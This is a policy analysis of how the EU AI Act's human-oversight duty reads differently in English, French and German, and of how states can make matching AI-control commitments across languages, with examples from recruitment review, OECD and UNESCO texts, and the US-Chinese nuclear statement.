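None of these sources is binding. AESIA's guide has no legal force, and Barot's work is a literature review. The EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, and its checklist is not intended as a formal compliance test.

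AESIA interprets *vigilancia* as more than watching. It says that for oversight to be effective, "people must have control over the system". In high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. Its examples include a smart insulin pump, where a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it, and software that proposes welfare payments, where an official considers each family's case individually.

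This goes further than Article 14, which requires approval of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification. AESIA reasons that harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. A French or German agency could just as easily make this argument, because it is about risk.

The guide also shows that the same English term can have different meanings. AESIA uses "human-on-the-loop" for someone who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them, whereas Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" for someone who watches the system live. Two companies could both promise a "human on the loop" in English and give that person quite different jobs.

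The Act's French term is *contrôle humain*, but the English edition of Barot's review mostly alternates between "supervision", "oversight" and "intervention". It cites a 2017 CNIL report whose English title is about how humans can remain "in control", while the French title uses *garder la main* (literally "keep the hand"), which avoids both *contrôle* and *maîtrise*. Barot's test is whether the reviewer has a genuine alternative to the system's output. An inspector who stamps every file would fail that test, although stamping files is a *contrôle* in one ordinary sense.

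Barot supports this with a ruling on data protection law. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A bank employee still formally decided on each loan, but according to Barot, staff systematically followed the score. The ruling suggests that the Court would look at what the employee does, whatever the job is called, although the case did not concern the AI Act or the word *contrôle*.

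The EDPS defines "effective" oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This is a stricter standard than the French *effectif* in its everyday sense of "actual". The EDPS gives the example of a Polish system that, from 2014 to 2019, sorted jobseekers into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change the classification, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Better legal wording would not have reduced the advisers' workload or replaced those managers.

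The EDPS checklist covers operators' working conditions. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while overseeing the system, and the authority to stop the whole system without reprisals. The checklist doesn't specify the maximum workload. It also states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use, so a high rate of corrections can be a bad sign even when the corrections are right.

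The European Commission has said less about oversight itself. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on the compliance duties is to follow. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect under the draft on whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by showing that it already has the human oversight the article requires.

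Commission guidance could still do a lot to align national practice, because national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) calls human oversight a "mandatory risk control" that must be possible throughout a system's lifecycle. This reading is broader than Article 14(1), which covers only the period of use. It is weak evidence of how German authorities will apply *Aufsicht*, because VDE is a German technical association without regulatory powers.

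The advice comes from the same psychological research, which may explain why it varies less than the vocabulary. Barot and the EDPS, for example, both draw on an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. When the software gave bad recommendations, the clinicians chose worse than they did without it. Clinicians are presumably as prone to this under the French term *contrôle* as under the German term *Aufsicht*.

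### A reviewer with 400 applicants a day

Suppose a company's software recommends inviting or rejecting each of 400 job applicants a day, and one reviewer signs off on every recommendation. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 72 seconds per applicant, or 63 with an hour of breaks. The reviewer's signature would not take the software out of the high-risk category. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives almost the same example, with a human resources manager who signs off on the final hire.

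A manager who had read only the heading of Article 14 might organise the job differently in each language.

- **Oversight:** The reviewer watches how the system performs, looks into anything odd and can stop it. Most of the 400 recommendations go out without anyone reading the application.
- **Contrôle:** If the manager takes the word to mean a check, the reviewer compares every recommendation with the application and records the result, at 72 seconds each. If the manager takes it to mean power, the reviewer may skip most applications but must be able to change the ranking.
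- **Aufsicht:** The reviewer has a continuing responsibility to prevent harm. The reviewer need not read everything, but must look harder once there are signs of trouble, and the manager must choose someone suitable and keep an eye on them.

These first impressions are plausible, but a lawyer in any of the three languages could argue for a different one. In all three versions, Article 14(4) requires the software to give the reviewer the same five capabilities, including the power to reject a recommendation and to stop the system, so ticking boxes or watching a dashboard is not enough.

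Article 14(4) does not specify how long a review should take, and its duties fall mainly on the provider. The company that gave one person 400 applications is the deployer, whose staffing falls under Article 26(2). That article requires deployers to give their overseers "the necessary support", which surely includes enough time to do the job. A company could therefore use software that complies with Article 14 and still breach Article 26.

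A reviewer with 72 seconds per applicant has little time to deliberate, and Barot reports that people with very little time tend to follow the algorithm. One remedy is to let the reviewer form a view before seeing the recommendation, but that takes longer. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) adds that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. If the reviewer needs three minutes to write up each override, 20 overrides take an hour, in which the reviewer could have assessed 50 other applicants.

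The company could divide the time differently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and that 12 of those errors are among the 80 recommendations the software marks as least certain. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 40% of errors when spending 72 seconds on each recommendation, but 90% when spending at least four minutes.

| Arrangement | Time per application read | Errors caught, out of 20 |
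|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads all 400 | 72 seconds | 8 |
| One reviewer reads a random 40 | 12 minutes | about 2 |
| One reviewer reads the 80 least certain and a random 20 of the rest | 5 minutes and 4 minutes | about 11 |
| Five reviewers read all 400 | 6 minutes | 18 |

A company with one reviewer catches fewer errors by checking every application than by skipping 300 of them. If such a company took *contrôle* to mean a check on each file, it would get worse protection for the same money. AESIA's advice to validate every action makes much more sense with five reviewers than with one.

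The random sample is the worst arrangement for today's applicants, though it is a good way to measure how often the software makes mistakes. The EDPS accepts sampling where nobody can review every decision, but warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It suggests sampling more heavily where the system's confidence is lower, as in the third arrangement. That works only if the software's confidence scores are reliable, and Barot points out that they aren't always.

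Catching two errors out of 20 probably wouldn't count as effective oversight in any language, at least where the company could easily do better. It is much less clear whether catching 11 would be enough.

### How an authority could test it

A duty that nobody can test leaves room for local interpretation, because inspectors with no way to measure compliance must rely on a general idea of what oversight is. Langer and colleagues, one of whom works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". A company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible.

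Checklists do not fully solve this. Langer and colleagues' sample questions include whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The company with one reviewer could answer yes to all three and still miss 12 of the 20 errors.

The override rate isn't a much better measure. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. As DLA Piper notes, a very low override rate can be a good sign or a bad one. To tell which, the authority needs to know how many recommendations were wrong.

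A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Langer and colleagues describe similar studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and properly correct bad outputs. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice it and enter the right one.

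AESIA would allow forced errors, which are planted to test reviewers, only in a test environment, because a planted error could become a real one. The EDPS checklist envisages planting anomalies regularly, wherever this would not harm individuals or the operators' performance. A company that tests its reviewers during ordinary work could therefore satisfy the EDPS but depart from AESIA's advice. Both documents describe the practice as part of human oversight, and they disagree about its safety.

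Such tests are expensive, partly because a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer finds 8 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. If the reviewer finds 40 of 100, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%. The company might have to repeat the test whenever it updates the software or replaces the reviewer. Langer and colleagues add that designing and interpreting these studies takes training in fields such as psychology, which few small companies have. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment only when a checklist gives an unclear result, though the Act sets no pass mark even for this combined approach.

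### What a European standard could settle

European standards are the most promising way to settle on one meaning in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. An authority in Lyon that disagreed would have to rebut that presumption, and a general argument about the meaning of *contrôle* would do little to help.

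The standard on human oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, gives its number as prEN 18229-3 and the deadline for comments as 7 October 2026. (Older guidance, including AESIA's, refers to EN 18229-1, because oversight was originally part of a single document with logging and transparency.)

As a temporary measure, CEN and CENELEC can publish urgent AI standards without a formal vote if the comment stage has a positive result. They then deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they skip the vote here, a national body that objected to an ambiguous term in October might have to wait until the second edition for its objection to be addressed.

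EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, gives a rough idea of the timing. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its comment stage in late October 2025 and adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, the oversight standard would be ready in spring 2027, several months before Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment software. Citation in the Official Journal is a further step and could take longer.

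The standards have simpler language rules than the Act. The cover of the sister draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists three official versions, in English, French and German. A national member can translate a standard into another language, and the translation has the same status as the official versions once the member has notified it. Members, including the British, Swiss and Turkish standards bodies, must adopt the final standard unchanged.

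In practice, the English text comes first. DIN gives the draft the German title *Menschliche Aufsicht*, but the text it released for comment is in English. German engineers therefore commented on "human oversight" and will get the term *Aufsicht* later. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document in preparation, also has "menschliche Aufsicht" in its German title and English as its original language, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

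The draft covers much of what the Act leaves open. According to DIN's list, its clauses address reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically impossible. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These categories include both a weekly audit and a person with a stop button, so no one has to choose which of them counts as oversight.

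The draft standard has separate clauses for "disregard", "override" and "reverse". The French version of the Act suggests that a reviewer must be able to replace a result, while the German version suggests that the reviewer need only be able to cancel it. A precise definition of the override function would largely settle this question for providers who follow the standard, though a careless French translation of the standard could bring the problem back.

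The standard cannot change the Act, and the Court of Justice could still decide that following it was not enough in a particular case. According to DIN's summary of its scope, it is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market, whereas the employer is responsible for the 72 seconds. The draft does have clauses on overload and on measures for the deployer to carry out. If the final version led providers to state a maximum number of applications per hour in their instructions for use, an employer who exceeded it would struggle to defend doing so, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions.

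### Other reasons why practice may differ

National employment law may well matter more to the company with 400 applicants than the heading of Article 14. A German company with a works council needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, even where AI helps to draw them up. A French employer must inform the equivalent body before using recruitment tools but does not need its consent. A German works council could insist on a second reviewer as a condition of its consent. The company's German office would then have stricter oversight than its French one because of employment law rather than the word *Aufsicht*.

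An authority's resources affect which kind of proof it asks for. A small team can read AESIA's 32 documents (20 from the provider, 11 from the deployer and one from both) at a desk, but an experiment with planted errors needs specialists and access to the company's staff. Two authorities could agree completely on what Article 14 means, and one would still let the 72-second reviewer pass because it saw only the paperwork.

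The sector matters at least as much. A doctor who approves insulin doses has minutes to prevent an injury, while a recruiter can often withdraw a rejection the next day. Langer and colleagues also expect overseers to need different skills in different sectors, such as sustained vigilance for self-driving cars and perhaps training in ethical reasoning for hiring and credit. Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the risk and context, so some of this variation is deliberate.

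Whichever word the law uses for control, employers' incentives can undermine oversight. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing 400 applications a day will probably put speed ahead of careful review. The EDPS describes a study by the Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. Those given advice were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

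Once Article 14 applies, comparing countries that share a language could roughly separate the effect of the words from these other causes. Germany and Austria share the German text, France and Luxembourg can use the same French one, and Ireland and Malta both have English as an official language. If the German and Austrian authorities treat the same recruitment software differently, *Aufsicht* cannot be the reason. If authorities that share a language keep agreeing with each other and disagreeing with the rest, even in the same sector and with similar resources, the wording would be a much more likely cause.

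## Whether states can make matching commitments in different languages

Inside the EU, the Court of Justice can give 24 language versions one meaning. States that make promises to one another about AI often have no such court. What they can aim for is interoperable commitments, meaning commitments by different states or bodies that the same conduct can meet and that each side can check and recognise. The worry that wording gets in the way is an argument in four steps:

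1. Commitments match only if the parties share a meaning.
2. The words for control differ in meaning from one language to another.
3. The difference survives when officials and lawyers interpret the texts.
4. States may therefore believe that they have agreed when they have not, or they may be unable to check each other.

Step 1 is too strong. If one country requires a nurse to confirm every result from triage software, and its neighbour requires that a nurse be able to switch the software off, a supplier can build both functions into one product. The regulators would have to accept each other's inspections, but they would not need a common word. A common word is not enough either, since Turkey and Norway accepted the same English phrase in Geneva and still disagree about what it requires. The argument still works with the weaker premise that the parties must agree on which conduct counts.

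Many single words, such as the French *contrôle*, have no exact equivalent in other languages. Whether this leads states to make different commitments depends on the kind of text. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps to resolve differences between language versions of a treaty, but it does not cover political statements, so differences are most likely to last in those.

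### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Each government published its own readout, or account, of the meeting. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and a Chinese version by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua.

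| Subject | White House | Chinese ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | the same words | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 |
| AI in general | address risks, improve safety and cooperation, promote AI "for good for all" | improve cooperation, promote AI "for good for all" | as in the ministry's English |
| Military AI | develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | nothing | nothing |

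The Chinese sentence on nuclear weapons is ambiguous because the particle *de* (的) links the noun "decision" to the words before it without marking how many of them it covers. The sentence could mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading might demand more. If a president orders a strike and software then chooses which missile hits which target, a human has controlled the decision, but it is less clear that humans have controlled the weapons' use.

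The two governments seem to have understood each other on the central phrase. The Chinese ministry's English version has the same meaning as the American one, and the Chinese verb, *kòngzhì* (控制), implies power rather than mere checking.

Translation does not explain the bigger differences between the readouts. Only the White House readout mentions AI risks, AI safety and the prudent development of military AI. The ministry left these out in both English and Chinese, so either Chinese officials did not think Xi had agreed to them or they preferred not to publicise his agreement.

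None of the three versions mentions AI in its wording on nuclear weapons, although the surrounding sentences make the subject clear. English-speaking commentators have described the commitment differently. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes an agreement that humans, not AI, would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research group that warns about AI risk, describes an agreement that AI "should not be given control of nuclear weapons". These two summaries differ about as much as the two readings of the Chinese. Software that picks targets after a president's order is compatible with GZERO's summary but arguably not with MIRI's.

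The statement also leaves out how a leader reaches the decision. Under both its English and Chinese wording, a leader with five minutes to respond to an attack that only software had assessed would still control the decision. By contrast, the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, which covers assessing a warning as well as giving the order to fire.

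Neither government can check the other's promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a silo looks the same whatever software is used in the chain of command. The conclusion in step 4 is therefore only half right here, because better translation would not help the two states check each other.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are not legally binding, and only the English and French versions are official. Principle 1.2(b) in the current English text, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The French text, *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), has "capacité d'intervention et de surveillance humaines" (capacity for human intervention and monitoring).

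Recital 27 of the EU AI Act uses the phrase "human agency and oversight" in English, and the French version uses *contrôle humain* for "oversight". The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a network of data protection authorities, uses *surveillance humaine* in the French text of a resolution on automated decisions. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also uses *surveillance humaine*. So France has accepted *contrôle* in one forum and *surveillance* in others for the English word "oversight".

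The same conduct can meet France's commitments under both the OECD principle and the EU's AI Act, although the OECD text uses a noun that means monitoring and the Act uses a different one. A French official who had to show that France follows the OECD principle could point to Article 14 of the Act, which requires that people be able both to monitor a system and to intervene in it.

The French is sometimes clearer than the English. The plural *humaines* shows that both the intervention and the monitoring must be human, while "human agency and oversight" is ambiguous. Under Principle 1.4(b), people should be able to have dangerous systems "overridden", for which the French text uses *neutralisés* (neutralised). For overriding an output, the French text of the AI Act uses *remplacer* (replace). The French texts therefore distinguish disabling a system from replacing its output, while the English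 texts use "override" for both.

The French version of the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI originally went further than the English. The English referred to "capacity for human determination", while the *Recommandation du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) referred to "l'attribution de la capacité de décision finale à l'homme" (giving humans the capacity to make the final decision). A tax office that let software settle small refunds while staff watched and could step in would have fitted the English wording fairly well, but a French reader could have objected that the software was making the final decision. The difference mattered less because both versions gave the phrase only as an example of a safeguard. The 2024 revision replaced it. The OECD's published reasons for the revision include misuse, misinformation and safety, but not the mismatch between the two languages.

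#### UNESCO's Recommendation in three languages

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI dates from November 2021 and is voluntary. The table compares passages from the English text (UNESCO, 2022) with the French *Recommandation sur l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (UNESCO, 2022) and UNESCO's Chinese version.

| Paragraph | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | human oversight | surveillance humaine | 人类监督 (*rénlèi jiāndū*, human supervision) |
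| 36 | cede control | céder les fonctions de contrôle (cede the functions of *contrôle*) | 出让控制权 (*chūràng kòngzhìquán*, cede the power of control) |
| 39 | public scrutiny | contrôle public | 公众监督 (*gōngzhòng jiāndū*, public supervision) |
| 43 | audit | contrôle | 审计 (*shěnjì*, audit) |
| 51 | oversight mechanisms | mécanismes de supervision | 监督机制 (*jiāndū jīzhì*, supervision mechanisms) |

*(The table shortens the French and Chinese phrases in paragraph 51.)*

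The Chinese text is the most consistent of the three. It uses *jiāndū* for "oversight" throughout these passages and a separate word for "control". The French text uses two words for "oversight", and it uses *contrôle* for scrutiny, audit and the control that humans may cede to a machine.

This difference in wording could mislead readers of paragraph 36, which leaves humans the decision to "cede control in limited contexts". A hospital that lets software check prescriptions for errors has handed over some *fonctions de contrôle*, in the sense of checking, but it has not ceded *kòngzhìquán*, because doctors still decide what to prescribe. A French and a Chinese official could each report how often their hospitals "cede control" and count different things. The practical harm would be statistics that can't be compared, more than a broken promise, since the paragraph allows humans to cede control.

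Even a perfect translation would leave governments room to disagree about what counts as human oversight. Paragraph 35 extends the term to "inclusive public oversight", so one government could cite a parliamentary committee as its oversight, while another cited staff who can stop the system. Both would have some support in the text.

### What "controllable" means in Chinese policy

Chinese policy texts regularly state that AI should be *kěkòng* (可控), or "controllable". The 2024 Shanghai Declaration, for instance, emphasises safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. In such a list, controllability seems to be a property of the system, like reliability.

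A system is controllable only if somebody can control it. In control engineering, a system is controllable if some choice of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. Manheim and Homewood point out that this depends on knowing the system and getting enough feedback from it. Neither the engineering definition nor the words *kěkòng* and "controllable" specify who chooses the inputs.

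The people in question vary a good deal. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Take a chatbot that a city government buys for its residents:

- In the political sense, it is controllable if it never departs from the official line, and the power belongs to the authorities who set that line.
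- In the cybersecurity sense, it is controllable if attackers cannot hijack it, and the power belongs to whoever runs it.
- In the sense of domestic technology, often *zìzhǔ kěkòng* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"), it is controllable if no foreign supplier can cut it off, and the power belongs to the country.

The chatbot could pass all three tests even if no employee could correct a wrong answer about housing benefit. An American negotiator who took "controllable" to mean that the system had a stop button would be mistaken, and so would a Chinese negotiator who assumed that the Americans had accepted China's political controls. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a contest between the imperatives of control and growth, where "control" means control by the leadership rather than by the person using the system.

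Other Chinese statements are much closer to the idea of a stop button. China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. A revised Chinese framework for AI safety adds a principle on preventing loss of control and mandates "ultimate human control", according to the state newspaper China Daily. In July 2026, Xi called for measures against loss of control (*shīkòng*, 失控) and for AI to be "always under human control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but thinks it unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of foreign AI safety researchers.

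Adding "human" narrows the meaning but doesn't specify which people have control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats controllability together with meaningful human control, which makes controllability a relation between people and a system, but those people could include censors. The English phrase "human control" is also unspecific, since the human could be a user, a company's engineer or an official.

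Of the wordings compared here, a joint commitment to "controllable AI" is the one states are most likely to understand differently. The term has several established meanings in one country's policy, no court would interpret the commitment, and each side could sincerely think it had kept its word. A commitment that a system's operator can halt it within ten seconds would be quite easy to translate into Chinese without changing its meaning.

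### Why vague words may be worth having

States often agree on a vague word because they would not agree on a precise one. UNESCO reports that all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation. They probably would not all have accepted Article 14's list of capabilities, even as voluntary guidance. According to GZERO Media, China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before the nuclear statement. A demand to specify which software may assess an attack warning might well have ended the discussions.

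A vague statement can still be useful. It gives officials on both sides something to quote at home and a starting point for later talks, and it makes announcing the opposite embarrassing. But vagueness is much more harmful in a promise that another country's safety depends on than in a statement of principles. If American planners took China's endorsement of "human control" to mean that Chinese officers check every attack warning by hand, they might misjudge how China would behave in a crisis.

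States can also cooperate by agreeing on shared tests, even when their legal terms differ. EU and US regulators rely on each other's inspections of many medicine factories, although they apply different laws. The US-Russian New START treaty of 2010 counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both sides knew this was inaccurate, but they could apply the rule by counting bombers.

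Oversight of civilian AI could work the same way. Two health regulators might agree that an overseer must catch nine out of ten planted errors and be able to stop the system within five seconds. Those numbers mean the same in French and Chinese, though the regulators would still have to agree on what counts as an error. UNESCO's Recommendation already encourages states to consider certifying AI systems and recognising each other's certificates. States would find it much harder to share tests for military AI, because a test that revealed how well officers supervise a weapon would also reveal how the weapon works.

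### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what people must be able to do | The content no longer depends on the heading | Fewer states will sign, and the verbs still need translating |
| Drafting in several languages at once | Drafters find ambiguities before adoption | Time and skilled drafters, more of both with each language |
| Agreed glossaries | Negotiators stop using one word in two senses | Little, but nobody has to follow them |
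| International standards | Parties get tests and measurements | Years of work, and compliance is usually voluntary |

Listing the capabilities that control requires has worked best for matching commitments across languages. In the AI Act, one list gives *contrôle*, *Aufsicht* and "oversight" nearly the same content, although some differences remain, such as *remplacer*. But detailed requirements can be hard to agree on. In the Geneva weapons talks, the experts reached consensus on their report only after removing several specific safeguards.

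AI diplomacy has involved little drafting in several languages. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) is marked "English only". The OECD's *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre de la Recommandation de l’OCDE* (2024), the French version of the report that proposed the OECD's 2024 revisions, lists English as its original language. Canada has much more experience, because its federal drafters have written laws in English and French side by side since the late 1970s. This helps, but some mismatches still get through. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court considered a money-laundering offence whose English text ended with a catch-all phrase that the French lacked. The court applied the narrower French meaning, and two men who had bought supposedly stolen goods from an undercover police officer kept their acquittals. Such mismatches would probably be harder to avoid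 at the UN, which has six official languages and 193 member states.

**Glossaries** take little effort to produce but have had modest results so far. Through their Trade and Technology Council, the EU and the United States published a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024. The list is not binding, and the AI Act defines its own terms without referring to it. It is also in English, so it cannot settle what *contrôle* means. A US-Chinese glossary would be more useful, particularly if it defined each sense of *kěkòng* separately.

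Shared definitions work better when lawmakers copy them. The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in 2023, and the Council of Europe convention uses almost the same wording, while the AI Act's wording is very close. Governments would disagree much more over a definition of oversight, because it would determine what people have to do, whereas the definition of an AI system only determines which systems a text covers.

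International standards offer the most detail, but they can leave open whether a person must be involved in control. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines controllability roughly as a property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. The other agent could be software, so a system might be controllable under the standard with no person involved. The European draft standard on human oversight should be more specific, but states outside the European standards bodies have no duty to adopt it.

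For states that want commitments they can rely on, the best choice seems to be a short list of capabilities with a test for each, plus a glossary, which would take little extra work. According to a DigiChina forum contribution by Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, a US-Chinese dialogue on AI was still taking shape in July 2026. If it returned to nuclear weapons, the two governments could promise never to launch in response to a warning that only software has assessed, and to require that a named office give every order to fire. These promises would be easy to translate into Chinese, but it is much less certain that both governments would sign them.
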